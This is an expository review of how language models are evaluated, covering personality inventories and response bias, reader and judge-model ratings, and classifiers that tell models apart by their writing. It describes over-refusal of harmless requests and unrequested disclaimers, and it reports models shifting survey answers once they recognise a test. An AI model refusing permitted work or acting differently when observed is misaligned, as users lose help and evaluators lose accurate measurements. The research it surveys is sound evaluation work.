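# Evaluation Instruments Built Around a Language Model's Own Behavioural Regularities

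## What an evaluation instrument is and what it means to calibrate one on people

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, following patterns in a very large body of training text. Developers and researchers use evaluation instruments to learn how a model tends to behave, such as how often it refuses requests, how much it hedges, and how long its answers are. An instrument is a fixed procedure made up of questions or prompts, a rule for scoring the responses, and an interpretation of what the score measures. Examples include a set of exam questions with an answer key, a personality questionnaire, and a panel of readers who grade answers under written instructions.

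Most of these procedures were calibrated on people. Psychologists fitted the questionnaires to human respondents, and developers check automatic graders against human opinion. Whether these instruments can describe a language model depends on where the model's habits come from and what the fitting did.

### How a model comes to have tendencies

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Repeating this over a vast amount of text produces fluent writing, but it also leaves biases, as Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) point out in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. They cite McCoy and colleagues, who found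 that models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text. For a pupil who can add, how often a total appears in print does not usually affect whether they get the sum right.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the network further on example dialogues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they also ask people to compare answers, fit a second model to those preferences, and train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Newer methods add rewards for results that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. Ibrahim and Cheng warn that training on preferences can introduce patterns nobody specified, such as rigid response styles or expressions of empathy where empathy makes the result worse.

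The finished network still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. At each step, the software around it draws one token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely ones. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ, but the underlying probabilities stay the same, so a tendency appears as a frequency over many runs.

A behavioural regularity is a tendency that recurs across runs, prompts or tasks. One example is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because the wording resembles a harmful one. Others are unrequested disclaimers, such as advice to consult a professional after an answer about stretching, and verbosity, which is writing more than the question needs. Grading against an answer key detects little of this, since a correct answer is still correct with a disclaimer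 and two hundred unnecessary words.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A construct is the property that an instrument is meant to measure, such as verbosity or extraversion. Verbosity can be measured by counting words, but nobody can observe extraversion directly, so psychologists measure it through items, the individual questions or statements of a test. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a test is built, using a personality inventory as its example. The builders start with a theory of the construct, here the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They write items and then calibrate the test by fitting it to people's answers. To do this, they give the items to a sample from a defined population, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and examine which answers vary together. They drop or rewrite the items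 that fail and repeat the process, holding some data back so that the final selection does not merely suit one sample.

One item of the inventory reads "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Respondents choose among five options, scored from 1 for "disagree strongly" to 5 for "agree strongly". Other items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait, so the scorer flips the points and a 5 becomes a 1. Reverse-keying guards against respondents who agree with whatever they read.

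Correlation expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. If a block of items correlate with one another and hardly at all with the rest, an analyst may infer a common dimension behind them, a factor. How strongly one item reflects the factor is its loading. Sühr and colleagues write the relation as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

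X = a + λξ + e

where X is the answer to the item, ξ the respondent's true level on the factor, a a constant, e noise, and λ the loading. In a human sample of 470 the inventiveness item had a loading of .60 on openness, and loadings between −.03 and .22 on the other four factors. By the usual rule of thumb, which counts .30 and above as high, the item belongs to openness alone. With standardised scores the square of the loading gives the share of variance that the factor explains, so openness accounts for about 36 per cent of the differences in people's answers to this item. The rest is noise and other influences, and for that reason a scale needs many items. Nothing guarantees that the loadings carry over to a new group of respondents; measurement invariance, the condition that equal levels of a trait give the same distribution of scores in every group, has to be tested separately.

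Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements, or two halves of one measurement, agree. People remember a questionnaire they filled in last week, which spoils a simple repetition, so psychologists often split one test in half and correlate the halves. Suppose the correlation r is .60. That figure describes a test half as long as the real one, and short tests are noisier. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the length:

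2r / (1 + r) = 1.20 / 1.60 = .75

Suppose a share r of the variance in each half's scores comes from true differences between respondents, and the remaining 1 − r comes from noise. When the scorer adds the halves, the variance from true differences quadruples because those differences are the same in both halves, while the variance from noise only doubles because the noise is independent. The true share of the total is then 4r / (4r + 2(1 − r)), which reduces to the formula. Cronbach's alpha, the figure that questionnaire studies report most often, summarises how strongly all the items of a scale vary together, given their number, so it does not depend on where the test is split.

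That derivation relies heavily on independence, which needs checking with language models. Sühr and colleagues ran the 60-item inventory on GPT-4 a hundred times, keeping each earlier answer in the conversation while the model produced the next. If a later answer merely repeats an earlier one, the halves of the test will agree for a reason unrelated to any trait. Their run also shows that repeatability and reliability can differ. GPT-4's scored answer never varied on 18 of the 60 items, and the researchers had to exclude those items from the analysis because a quantity that does not vary cannot correlate with anything.

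Validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may return a number, perhaps a steady one, even though the arm has no pulse. They adopt a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his co-workers, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In practice, researchers check the instrument against an outside measure, called a criterion. For a questionnaire on verbosity, the obvious criterion is the length of answers in ordinary use. If the questionnaire's scores are reliable but unrelated to that length, it is measuring something other than verbosity.

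### Three ways to calibrate on people

An instrument's human standard can come from people who took the test, from readers who rate the answers, or from a judge model that developers have tuned to agree with such readers, and each source has different blind spots.

Tests standardised on human respondents cover the ways in which people differ. The Big Five inventory has no item on telling the listener to see a doctor, so a model could attach that warning to nine answers in ten without changing any of its five scores. Scoring can also hide a pattern. If a model picks "agree a little" for every statement, an ordinary item earns 4 points and a reverse-keyed item 2, so a scale with equal numbers of each comes out at exactly 3, the midpoint. Human averages in one reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66 across the five traits, so the model's profile looks unremarkable. Sühr and colleagues cite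 earlier work that observed such constant answering in instruction-tuned models. Reverse-keying, a precaution against the same habit in people, averages the pattern away. Coding can hide refusals too. In the GPT-4 run, the researchers coded every refusal to answer as "neutral; no opinion", which is defensible because the form has no option for refusals, but it erases a regularity that many users would want to know about.

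School and professional examiners rate questions by their difficulty for people and have no reason to vary how common the correct answer is as a piece of text. Exam scores will therefore not reveal the sensitivity to answer frequency that McCoy and colleagues found.

When human readers rate a model's answers, the standard is their judgement of one answer, or of two side by side. This works fairly well for over-refusal, since readers can see at once that a model is wrong to refuse to explain how to stop a computer process. Disclaimers are harder to judge this way because the regularity is how often they appear, and a single disclaimer can be sensible, such as advice to call a doctor in an answer about chest pain. If a model adds a disclaimer to 30 per cent of its answers, a reader who sees three answers drawn at random has about one chance in three of seeing no disclaimer (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7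 = 0.34), and a reader who does see one cannot tell a rate of 30 per cent from a rate of 10. More readers do not solve the problem, because even a thousand satisfied readers only produce a high average rating, which does not measure how often disclaimers appear. Verbosity may even raise the score if readers take length for thoroughness.

Raters who see only the result also can't tell how it was achieved. In *Position*, a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by threats. Behavioural scientists use the term equifinality for different processes that lead to the same outcome. The paper also gives a real case from robot control, in which researchers restricted a controller to two outputs, full on and full off. It matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks,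 although such switching can damage physical hardware. The benchmark score was correct, but it did not depend on how the controller achieved it.

A judge model is a language model that grades the output of other models. Developers write a grading prompt for it or train it on human ratings, measure how often its verdicts match those of readers, and keep the version that matches best. A judge can grade more answers than any panel could read, but this tuning can make it miss patterns that readers ignore. Suppose readers pay no attention to closing disclaimers. A judge that marks answers down for disclaimers will disagree with readers more often than a judge that ignores them, so the tuning will favour the judge that ignores them. The tuning therefore treats a correct observation about the model as a grading error. The judge may also share biases with the models it grades, such as favouring long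 answers, and agreement with readers cannot expose a bias that readers share. Developers can instruct a judge only to count disclaimers, but it then detects only a pattern that somebody already suspected, and its agreement with readers on general quality is little evidence of how well it counts.

Human calibration is still appropriate for some questions, such as whether an answer helps a person. Ibrahim and Cheng, despite their criticism, want to add other methods to the human-centred ones rather than replace them. The difficulty arises when the question is about the model's own recurring behaviour. Several groups have responded by rewriting questionnaires around what models do, or by inferring traits from records of agents at work.

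### Studying machines on their own terms

The idea behind such efforts predates today's chatbots. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, called for an empirical science of intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". They observed that these systems were mostly studied by the people who had built them, who tend to check whether a system performs its intended function. They took four questions about any behaviour from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquired it, what function sustains it, and how it evolved. They also distinguished two study designs that later instruments rely on. A within-machine study compares one system across conditions and looks for constants in its behaviour, which are close to behavioural regularities. A between-machine study compares several systems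 in the same condition. They warned against excessive zoomorphism as well as anthropomorphism, since machines may behave in ways that no living thing does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the programme to language models, and *Is this machine playing?* (2026) uses the ethologist's ethogram, a catalogue of recurring activities, to describe agents left without an objective on a simulated island.

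Animal research shows that judging other species by a human standard can lead us to overestimate or underestimate them, a warning that Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, extend to AI. The classic case of overestimation is Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out answers to sums. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of a 2025 conference lecture, recounts how a board of experts declared his ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight; the horse had been reacting to faces. Elephants, by contrast, were underestimated. They did poorly on problems that required a stick to reach food, and Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*,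 suspected that the task was at fault because it treated the trunk like a primate's hand. An elephant finds food by smell and touch at the tip of its trunk, and gripping a stick curls the tip away. The researchers hung fruit out of reach and provided both sticks and something to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, never used a stick to get the food. In his seventh session, however, he rolled a plastic cube under a branch he had failed to pull down, stepped up and took the branch with his trunk. The next day he used the cube in the same way to reach food. Later he fetched the cube from out of sight, and used a tractor tyre when the cube was gone. The two females tested with him never moved their tub in 28 sessions. One animal out of three is thin evidence about elephants in general, but it shows that the failures with sticks had not settled what an elephant can do.

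## Measurement theory: why a human test may measure something else in a model

The elephants' failures with sticks were at least visible. A language model that takes a personality inventory usually fills in the whole form, and the scoring key turns the answers into a profile whether or not the profile means anything. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues use the way such tests are built to explain how a meaningless profile can arise.

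The builders of a test must choose the traits, write the items and fit them to a sample before anyone can infer a trait from a person's answers, or predict from the trait how someone in the same population will behave. A model takes the test after this work is finished, and the paper distinguishes two things that can then go wrong.

One reason is population mismatch, since the loadings come from data on English-speaking adults rather than models. The paper compares this to giving a six-year-old the SAT, the American college admission test, which would produce a score even though the test is designed for older adolescents. In principle, researchers can fix the mismatch by refitting the items to the new population.

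Construct mismatch is a deeper problem, because the five traits summarise how people, who have bodies and social lives, differ from one another. Even if the loadings were the same in a model, these might not be the traits worth measuring in it. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, uses the item "I worry about the future" as an example. Human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a self that persists, and a body that a threat can harm, and nobody has established that language models have these. Estimating new loadings would not solve this, because the problem is what the score is supposed to refer to.

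### Measurement invariance

Researchers can test for population mismatch. They start from the equation for an item's score given earlier, now with a subscript i because each item has its own constant, loading and noise:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

X_i is again the answer, ξ is the trait level and ε_i is the noise. The constant α_i is the expected score when ξ is zero. The loading λ_i is the rise in the expected score per unit of ξ, and equals the covariance of X_i and ξ divided by the variance of ξ. The same ξ appears in the equation for every item.

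The psychometrician William Meredith defined measurement invariance in 1993. A test X is invariant with respect to a group g if, at every trait level y and for every possible score,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of scoring at or below a given value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side describes members of group g whose trait level is y, and the right side describes everyone at that level. If the two sides are equal, group membership adds no information about the score once the trait level is known. Groups can still have different average scores if their trait levels differ. Invariance fails if two equally extraverted respondents tend to score differently because one belongs to a group that avoids the word "agree". A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings match across groups.

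The position paper illustrates a failure with the inventiveness item, which loaded .60 on openness in people. In a hundred runs of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so openness explained about 6 per cent of the item's variance instead of 36. The item loaded about as strongly on neuroticism (.24) and conscientiousness (−.21). By the usual threshold of .30, it measured none of the five traits.

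This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a standardised loading also depends on how much the respondents differ. A hundred runs of one model probably differ less than 470 people do. Suppose the item has the same unstandardised loading and the same noise in both groups, but the standard deviation of openness is only about a third as large among the runs. The standardised loading would still fall from .60 to .25. A proper test fits both groups together and compares unstandardised values. That requires a factor model that fits each group on its own, which the studies described below rarely achieved.

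### A respondent who always answers 4

The constant answering described earlier produces a normal-looking score with no trait behind it. A respondent who picks 4 for each of ten extraversion items, five of them reverse-keyed, scores

(5 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 3

Yet this average-looking respondent has agreed both that it is outgoing and that it is reserved, and no level of extraversion explains both answers. The same respondent would score 3.6 if only two of the ten items were reverse-keyed and 4 if none were, so whether it looks average or extraverted depends on the choice of items.

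For this reason the position paper puts little weight on findings that a model's average scores resemble people's. It follows the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that a good test should put a theory in "grave danger" of refutation. A human-like average is easy to explain, and researchers can always redescribe an unusual average as a different personality, so neither result counts against the claim that the model has a personality.

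Separating the two kinds of item exposes the constant answerer. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each respondent by a trait level θ and a response bias b, a pull towards one end of the scale regardless of content. With m for the midpoint, the expected raw averages, before any flipping, are

ordinary items: R_f = θ + b
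reverse-keyed items: R_r = 2m − θ + b

The trait θ moves the average on ordinary items (R_f) and the average on reverse-keyed items (R_r) in opposite directions, while the bias b moves both in the same direction. Therefore θ = m + (R_f − R_r)/2 and b = (R_f + R_r)/2 − m, where m is the scale's midpoint, here 3. A respondent who answers 4 to every item averages 4 on both sets, so θ is 3 and b is 1. A consistent extravert who averages 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones gets θ = 4 and b = 0.

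The same reasoning applies across a group of respondents, where the covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. If the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance.

### How models answered

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked for this bias in mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They gave each model a 50-item Big Five inventory, flipped its scores on the reverse-keyed items, and subtracted the average of those from its average on the ordinary items. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and the constant answerer above scores 2. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, far outside the usual range in a sample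 of just over a million people. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people but not clearly abnormal.

Three old models are a small sample, but Meyer and her co-authors tested 56, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok that they queried in April 2026, and compared them with 20,993 people on a 300-item inventory. They gave the models each item in a fresh conversation. Across the five traits, the correlation between average answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items ranged from −.82 to −.69 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in models. For neuroticism, the correlations were −.82 in people and +.68 in models, which correspond to a share due to bias of 9 per cent and 84 per cent. Across all five traits, that share was 9 to 16 per cent in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but excluding them did not change the sign of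 any correlation.

These percentages describe differences between models. If developers trained every model towards the same temperament, trait differences would shrink and the share due to bias would rise, even if each model really had that temperament. But the trait estimates should then cluster at a characteristic level, such as high agreeableness, and Meyer and colleagues found that they clustered near the midpoint. The sample is a more serious limit, because 46 of the 56 models were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models showed less bias, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their median matched that of people. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but their results are a reason not to apply the finding for the whole panel to the strongest systems.

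The cause is unclear. Sühr, Samadi and their co-authors suspected training on human preferences, since raters may favour a model that agrees with them. That would explain a bias towards agreement, but the larger study also found models that lean towards disagreement.

Meyer and her co-authors also examined 24 measures of risk preference, including tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles. In those tasks, labelling the risky gamble A in some problems and B in others is the equivalent of reverse-keying. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reversed items almost determined how strongly a model's answers varied together (a correlation of −.95, against −.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which a psychologist would call excellent. On balanced instruments, the agreement among items fell to about zero. Alpha therefore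 mostly reflected how the items were worded.

The human factor structure also fails to appear in models. Sühr, Samadi and their co-authors gave three models the 60-item inventory under a hundred short character descriptions, or personas, so that the answers would vary. In people, the items form five distinct groups, one for each trait. No model's answers formed these groups, however the questions were presented. With three sub-scales per trait, the comparative fit index was .90 for human answers and .50 to .55 for GPT-4's, where .95 or more counts as acceptable. Allowing for a general tendency to agree raised the human fit to roughly acceptable levels, but the same analysis reached no solution for the models. Because the personas supply variation, these results partly answer the objection that runs differ too little.

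*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) repeated the exercise with two other questionnaires: a 60-item inventory of six traits, including honesty-humility, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. It compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, in versions from 2023 and January 2024. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-trait scale, the other two models' answers had too little in common to justify extracting any factor. On the six-trait inventory, an exploratory analysis found factors for both models, but the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the strongest pattern in the answers followed the direction of the wording rather than the content. The people's answers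 also fit the published structure poorly, but they produced factors that made sense.

Human inventories may also fail for conversational agents more broadly. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), seven items of a short Big Five inventory belonged to no factor, and in an analysis limited to five factors, the first factor combined items from four traits.

### Scores that depend on the setting

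Balanced keying removes the pull towards one end of the scale, but it does not remove the habit of giving the answer that looks good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many of 100 Big Five items a model saw at once. With one item per prompt, GPT-4 scored near the midpoint on most traits. With twenty, its conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift over the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations. In a comparison of one item with ten, the shift was 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.18 for Llama 2. (The paper dates its tests to between August and December 2023, but names a Claude version from February 2024, so some of them must be later.)

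The reason is probably that a longer list makes the test easier to recognise. From five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five items. When the researchers reversed all the items, the shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree explains at most part of it. The remainder moves ordinary and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions, as a real trait would, so the decomposition into θ and b would count it as trait. People also flatter themselves in surveys, but an agreeableness score that depends on how many questions share a prompt cannot describe a fixed property of the model, even though alpha was above .8 for every trait in this study.

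Smaller changes to a test can also alter a model's answers. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) treats a self-assessment as valid only if the answers stay the same when the options are reordered, and concludes that models' self-assessments are unreliable. Lin's review describes work on moral dilemmas in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives and to put people before animals. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question also changed the judgements.

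### Evidence in favour of human tests

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that inventories gave reliable and valid scores for models in Google's PaLM family, with high convergent correlations, meaning that different tests of the same trait agreed closely. Response bias is a poor explanation for this agreement if both tests have balanced keying. The personas, which this study also used to create variation, are a better candidate. If a prompt describes an outgoing character, two extraversion tests will agree because the same description precedes both. The correlation is then good evidence that a model can keep up a described character, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves without one.

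Correlations between total scores can also have the expected sign when the expected factor structure is missing. Peereboom and colleagues found that honesty-humility correlated with the four dark traits at −.33 to −.57 in people and −.22 to −.24 in GPT-4. GPT-4's correlations were weaker but had the correct sign, so a researcher who checked only total scores might have judged the questionnaires valid for GPT-4, even though the factor analysis had found nothing to support the scores. GPT-3.5 would have failed even this simpler check, with correlations of about +.41. These findings don't directly refute the PaLM results. Sühr, Samadi and their co-authors allow that PaLM may simulate human personalities better than the models they tested, or that a 300-item inventory may fit better than one with 60.

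Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reach a favourable conclusion with a different instrument, a questionnaire based on the Technology Acceptance Model. In this theory of why people adopt a technology, perceived usefulness and ease of use lead to the intention to use it. The researchers adapted 13 statements from earlier questionnaires to cover Amazon's product recommendations and buying from Amazon again. They collected 500 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were released between 2022 and 2024, and one set from each of 248 people. Apart from Llama 2, whose answers about buying again were not consistent with one another, the models met the usual criteria. Items loaded on the intended factors, and the three factors were distinct. Usefulness and ease of use explained 44 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's purchase intentions, against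 60 per cent in people's.

This result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers made the runs differ. Raising the temperature produced too little variation, so they picked one statement at random, gave it a random answer, and let the model answer the rest with all earlier answers in view. The model may well give high answers after a planted 7 and low answers after a planted 2. The items would then correlate because earlier answers influence later ones, whatever the model's attitude to shopping. All 13 statements are positively worded, so the design cannot distinguish this influence from a consistent attitude. GPT-4o's alphas, from .91 to .96, are in the range that Meyer and her co-authors found for tests with few or no reversed items.

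A general drift upwards or downwards cannot fully explain the results, since it would not produce three distinct factors. But statements on the same factor are also worded alike. All four on ease of use begin with "It is easy to", so a model that gives similar answers to similar sentences would reproduce the grouping. The weights also differ between people and models. Ease of use had the larger effect on purchase intention for the human respondents (.65, against .22 for usefulness), while usefulness had the larger effect in all four models (.46 against .30 in GPT-4o, for example). Li and colleagues use a lenient standard, counting the models as agreeing with people because the effects are positive in both.

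Perhaps the rating scale is at fault and the human construct is sound. Ye and colleagues, who infer values from what models write in free text, report that the results largely reproduce the structure that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz found in people, where compatible values such as benevolence and universalism lie close together and conflicting ones lie far apart. If this holds up, part of the failure described above comes from multiple-choice items, because free text has no "agree" option to favour. However, if a language model is used to infer the values, it has learned from human writing which values go together and may impose that structure on the text. Researchers could check this by giving it texts that deliberately combine values that rarely occur together in people. Questionnaires may also not be the only problem, since the bias appeared in the gambling tasks too, and those do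 not ask for self-descriptions.

The broadest defence of existing tests is that they need only rank models, not measure a trait. Moritz Hardt, whose 2025 account of machine learning benchmarks the position paper discusses, argues this and adds that rankings are often stable. When researchers rebuilt two standard image-recognition tests from new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed largely the same. Engineers can use such a ranking to guide their work without a theory of intelligence.

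Sühr, Dorner and colleagues accept the argument but narrow its scope. They cite evidence that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out comparing models with people. They also cite work in which performance on an original test was unrelated, or even inversely related, to performance on its replacement. Averages also depend on the mix of questions. MMLU, a widely used exam for models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so an improvement in law raises a model's overall score more than the same improvement in chemistry. Rankings also require agreement on what counts as better. Engineers can rank models by accuracy in recognising images, but it is not obvious that the most cautious or the briefest model should rank first.

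### Underrating a model because it works differently

Researchers who distrust human tests can make the opposite mistake and underrate language models. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias that lead to this. The first, auxiliary oversight, is taking a poor result as proof that an ability is missing when some other demand of the task got in the way. Elephants' trouble with sticks is an example from animal research, since gripping the stick interfered with their sense of smell. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a good result because the process behind it differs from the human one.

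The first objection may apply to some of the negative results above. Sühr, Samadi and their co-authors let the GPT models produce only one token per item and recorded any reply outside the permitted letters as a 3. This method would miss a tendency that appears only when a model can write a few sentences. Items such as "I like to go to parties" pose another problem, because a model cannot attend parties. Meyer and her co-authors therefore leave open whether the instruments are at fault or the models lack stable dispositions. If a model's answers don't show the human factor structure, there is little reason to attribute the five human traits to it, but it may still have regular tendencies that none of these inventories covers.

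Mechanistic chauvinism is harder to identify, because how a model produces an answer sometimes matters. Lin's review lists as a threat to validity that a model may endorse "I feel anxious in social situations" merely because such words often occur together. This objection is sound if the score is meant to measure anxiety as people have it. Using it against the claim that a model regularly hedges its answers would be chauvinism, because that claim is only about output. Lin recommends "computational analogs", constructs that keep the theoretical role of a human trait but allow for a different mechanism. Caution in a model could then mean that it commits less firmly to an answer when the evidence is weak, whether or not anything in it resembles worry.

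## Comparison of outputs: patterns that ratings of single answers do not show

An invented example shows how large a difference in habits average ratings can miss. Two models each answer 100 questions from the same pool, and readers rate every answer from 1 to 5. Both models average 4.1. Model A opens 60 of its answers with a disclaimer, and model B opens 10 that way. The ratings show no difference, but a test of two proportions does. It pools the disclaimers (70 in 200 answers, or .35) and divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance:

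z = (.60 − .10) / √(.35 × .65 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = .50 / .0675 ≈ 7.4

If the two models had the same underlying rate, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 about once in twenty comparisons, and a value of 7.4 would practically never occur.

Ratings may not reveal the habit even if readers dislike it. Suppose each disclaimer lowers an answer's rating by a tenth of a point. A's average rating falls by .06 and B's by .01, a gap of .05. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 100 ratings is √(2/100), or .14, so chance can easily hide the gap. A gap of .05 would equal two standard errors only with about 3,200 answers from each model.

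### Answers and distributions of answers

A reader can rate an answer without seeing any others. A disclaimer rate of 60 per cent, however, describes the distribution from which a model's answers come. It is easy to compute by marking each answer 1 or 0 for whether it contains a disclaimer and averaging the marks, but somebody must first think of counting disclaimers. Repetitiveness cannot be measured by marking answers separately. If a model gives the same excellent answer fifty times, a reader who rates each one on its own will give fifty excellent ratings and miss the repetition, because detecting it requires comparing answers to the same prompt.

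In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) treat a text generator as what economists call a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes. Average ratings of two generators' outputs show which generator a reader prefers only if the reader ranks generators by expected value. A reader may prefer generator X's output to generator Y's in more than half of all pairs and still reject X because it sometimes fails catastrophically.

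Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that a five-point scale can reverse a preference. Suppose a reader values stories on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Every story from X is worth 3.0 and gets a 3. Half of Y's stories are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. Y's stories are worth less than X's on average (2.6) but get a higher average rating (3.5).

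Their remedy is to show readers several outputs from both systems and ask how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. They listed five preferences they expected to find, then tried the method on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. The new method recovered all five preferences, while averaged ratings recovered two. The comparison assumes that the expectations were right, chiefly that readers prefer stories from larger models. The method also measures only preference, and a reader may correctly sense that one system is more tiresome without noticing that it opens most answers in the same way.

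### Naming the model that wrote a text

When researchers don't know which habit to count, they can train a program to find any difference between models' outputs. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. They took a text embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers reflecting its wording and meaning, trained it further on 10,000 texts from each model, and tested it on 1,000 new texts from each. If the models' answers came from the same distribution, the classifier could do no better than chance, so higher accuracy is evidence of a difference.

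Such accuracy depends on how many answers from the same model are judged together, as the invented pair of models shows. A rule that attributes every answer with a disclaimer to A and every other answer to B is right for 60 of A's 100 answers and 90 of B's 100, or 75 per cent overall. Given ten answers from one of the two models, a rule that attributes them to A if at least four have disclaimers, and otherwise to B, is right about 97 per cent of the time.

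Sun and colleagues studied three groups of models, most of them from 2024. The chat group consisted of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The instruction-tuned group had four smaller open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The base group had the same four models before any post-training, and these continued passages of web text instead of answering requests. The classifier identified which model wrote a single text 97.1 per cent of the time in the chat group, where chance is 20 per cent. Its accuracy was 96.3 per cent in the instruction-tuned group and 87.3 per cent in the base group, and chance is 25 per cent in both. Post-training cannot be the only source of the differences, because the base models are already distinguishable.

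Several checks make a fluke unlikely. Four older embedding models trained in the same way reached 90 to 92 per cent accuracy on the chat group. Classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts scored between 88 and 99 per cent on answers to three others. Telling the instruction-tuned models to write at most 100 words lowered accuracy only to 93.0 per cent, and asking them for plain text lowered it to 91.4. Related models were harder to tell apart, and accuracy for four sizes of Qwen was 59.8 per cent (chance is 25). When the researchers kept one Llama model and changed only the sampling method, the classifier's accuracy in distinguishing two methods was at most 59.6 per cent (chance is 50). The patterns therefore depend much more on the model than on the sampling method.

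To find out which features of the texts carried the signal, Sun and colleagues removed or rewrote parts of them and trained a new classifier on each version. Each classifier's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Version of the text | Chat | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
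| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Chance | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Most of the signal remains when the words are shuffled, which destroys the grammar and the argument but keeps the vocabulary. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs still reached 85.5 per cent accuracy on the chat group. Most of the phrases it relied on were connecting ones: "certainly", "such as" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. The first token of an answer was enough for about 50 per cent accuracy.

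Accuracy also stayed above 90 per cent for the chat and instruction-tuned groups after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as wording. That is plausible, but a paraphrase or translation usually keeps the number and order of the points and much of the layout. A one-paragraph summary removes most of these, and accuracy on the chat group fell to 58.1 per cent when the answers were summarised this way. That is still almost three times chance, so some difference in content remains.

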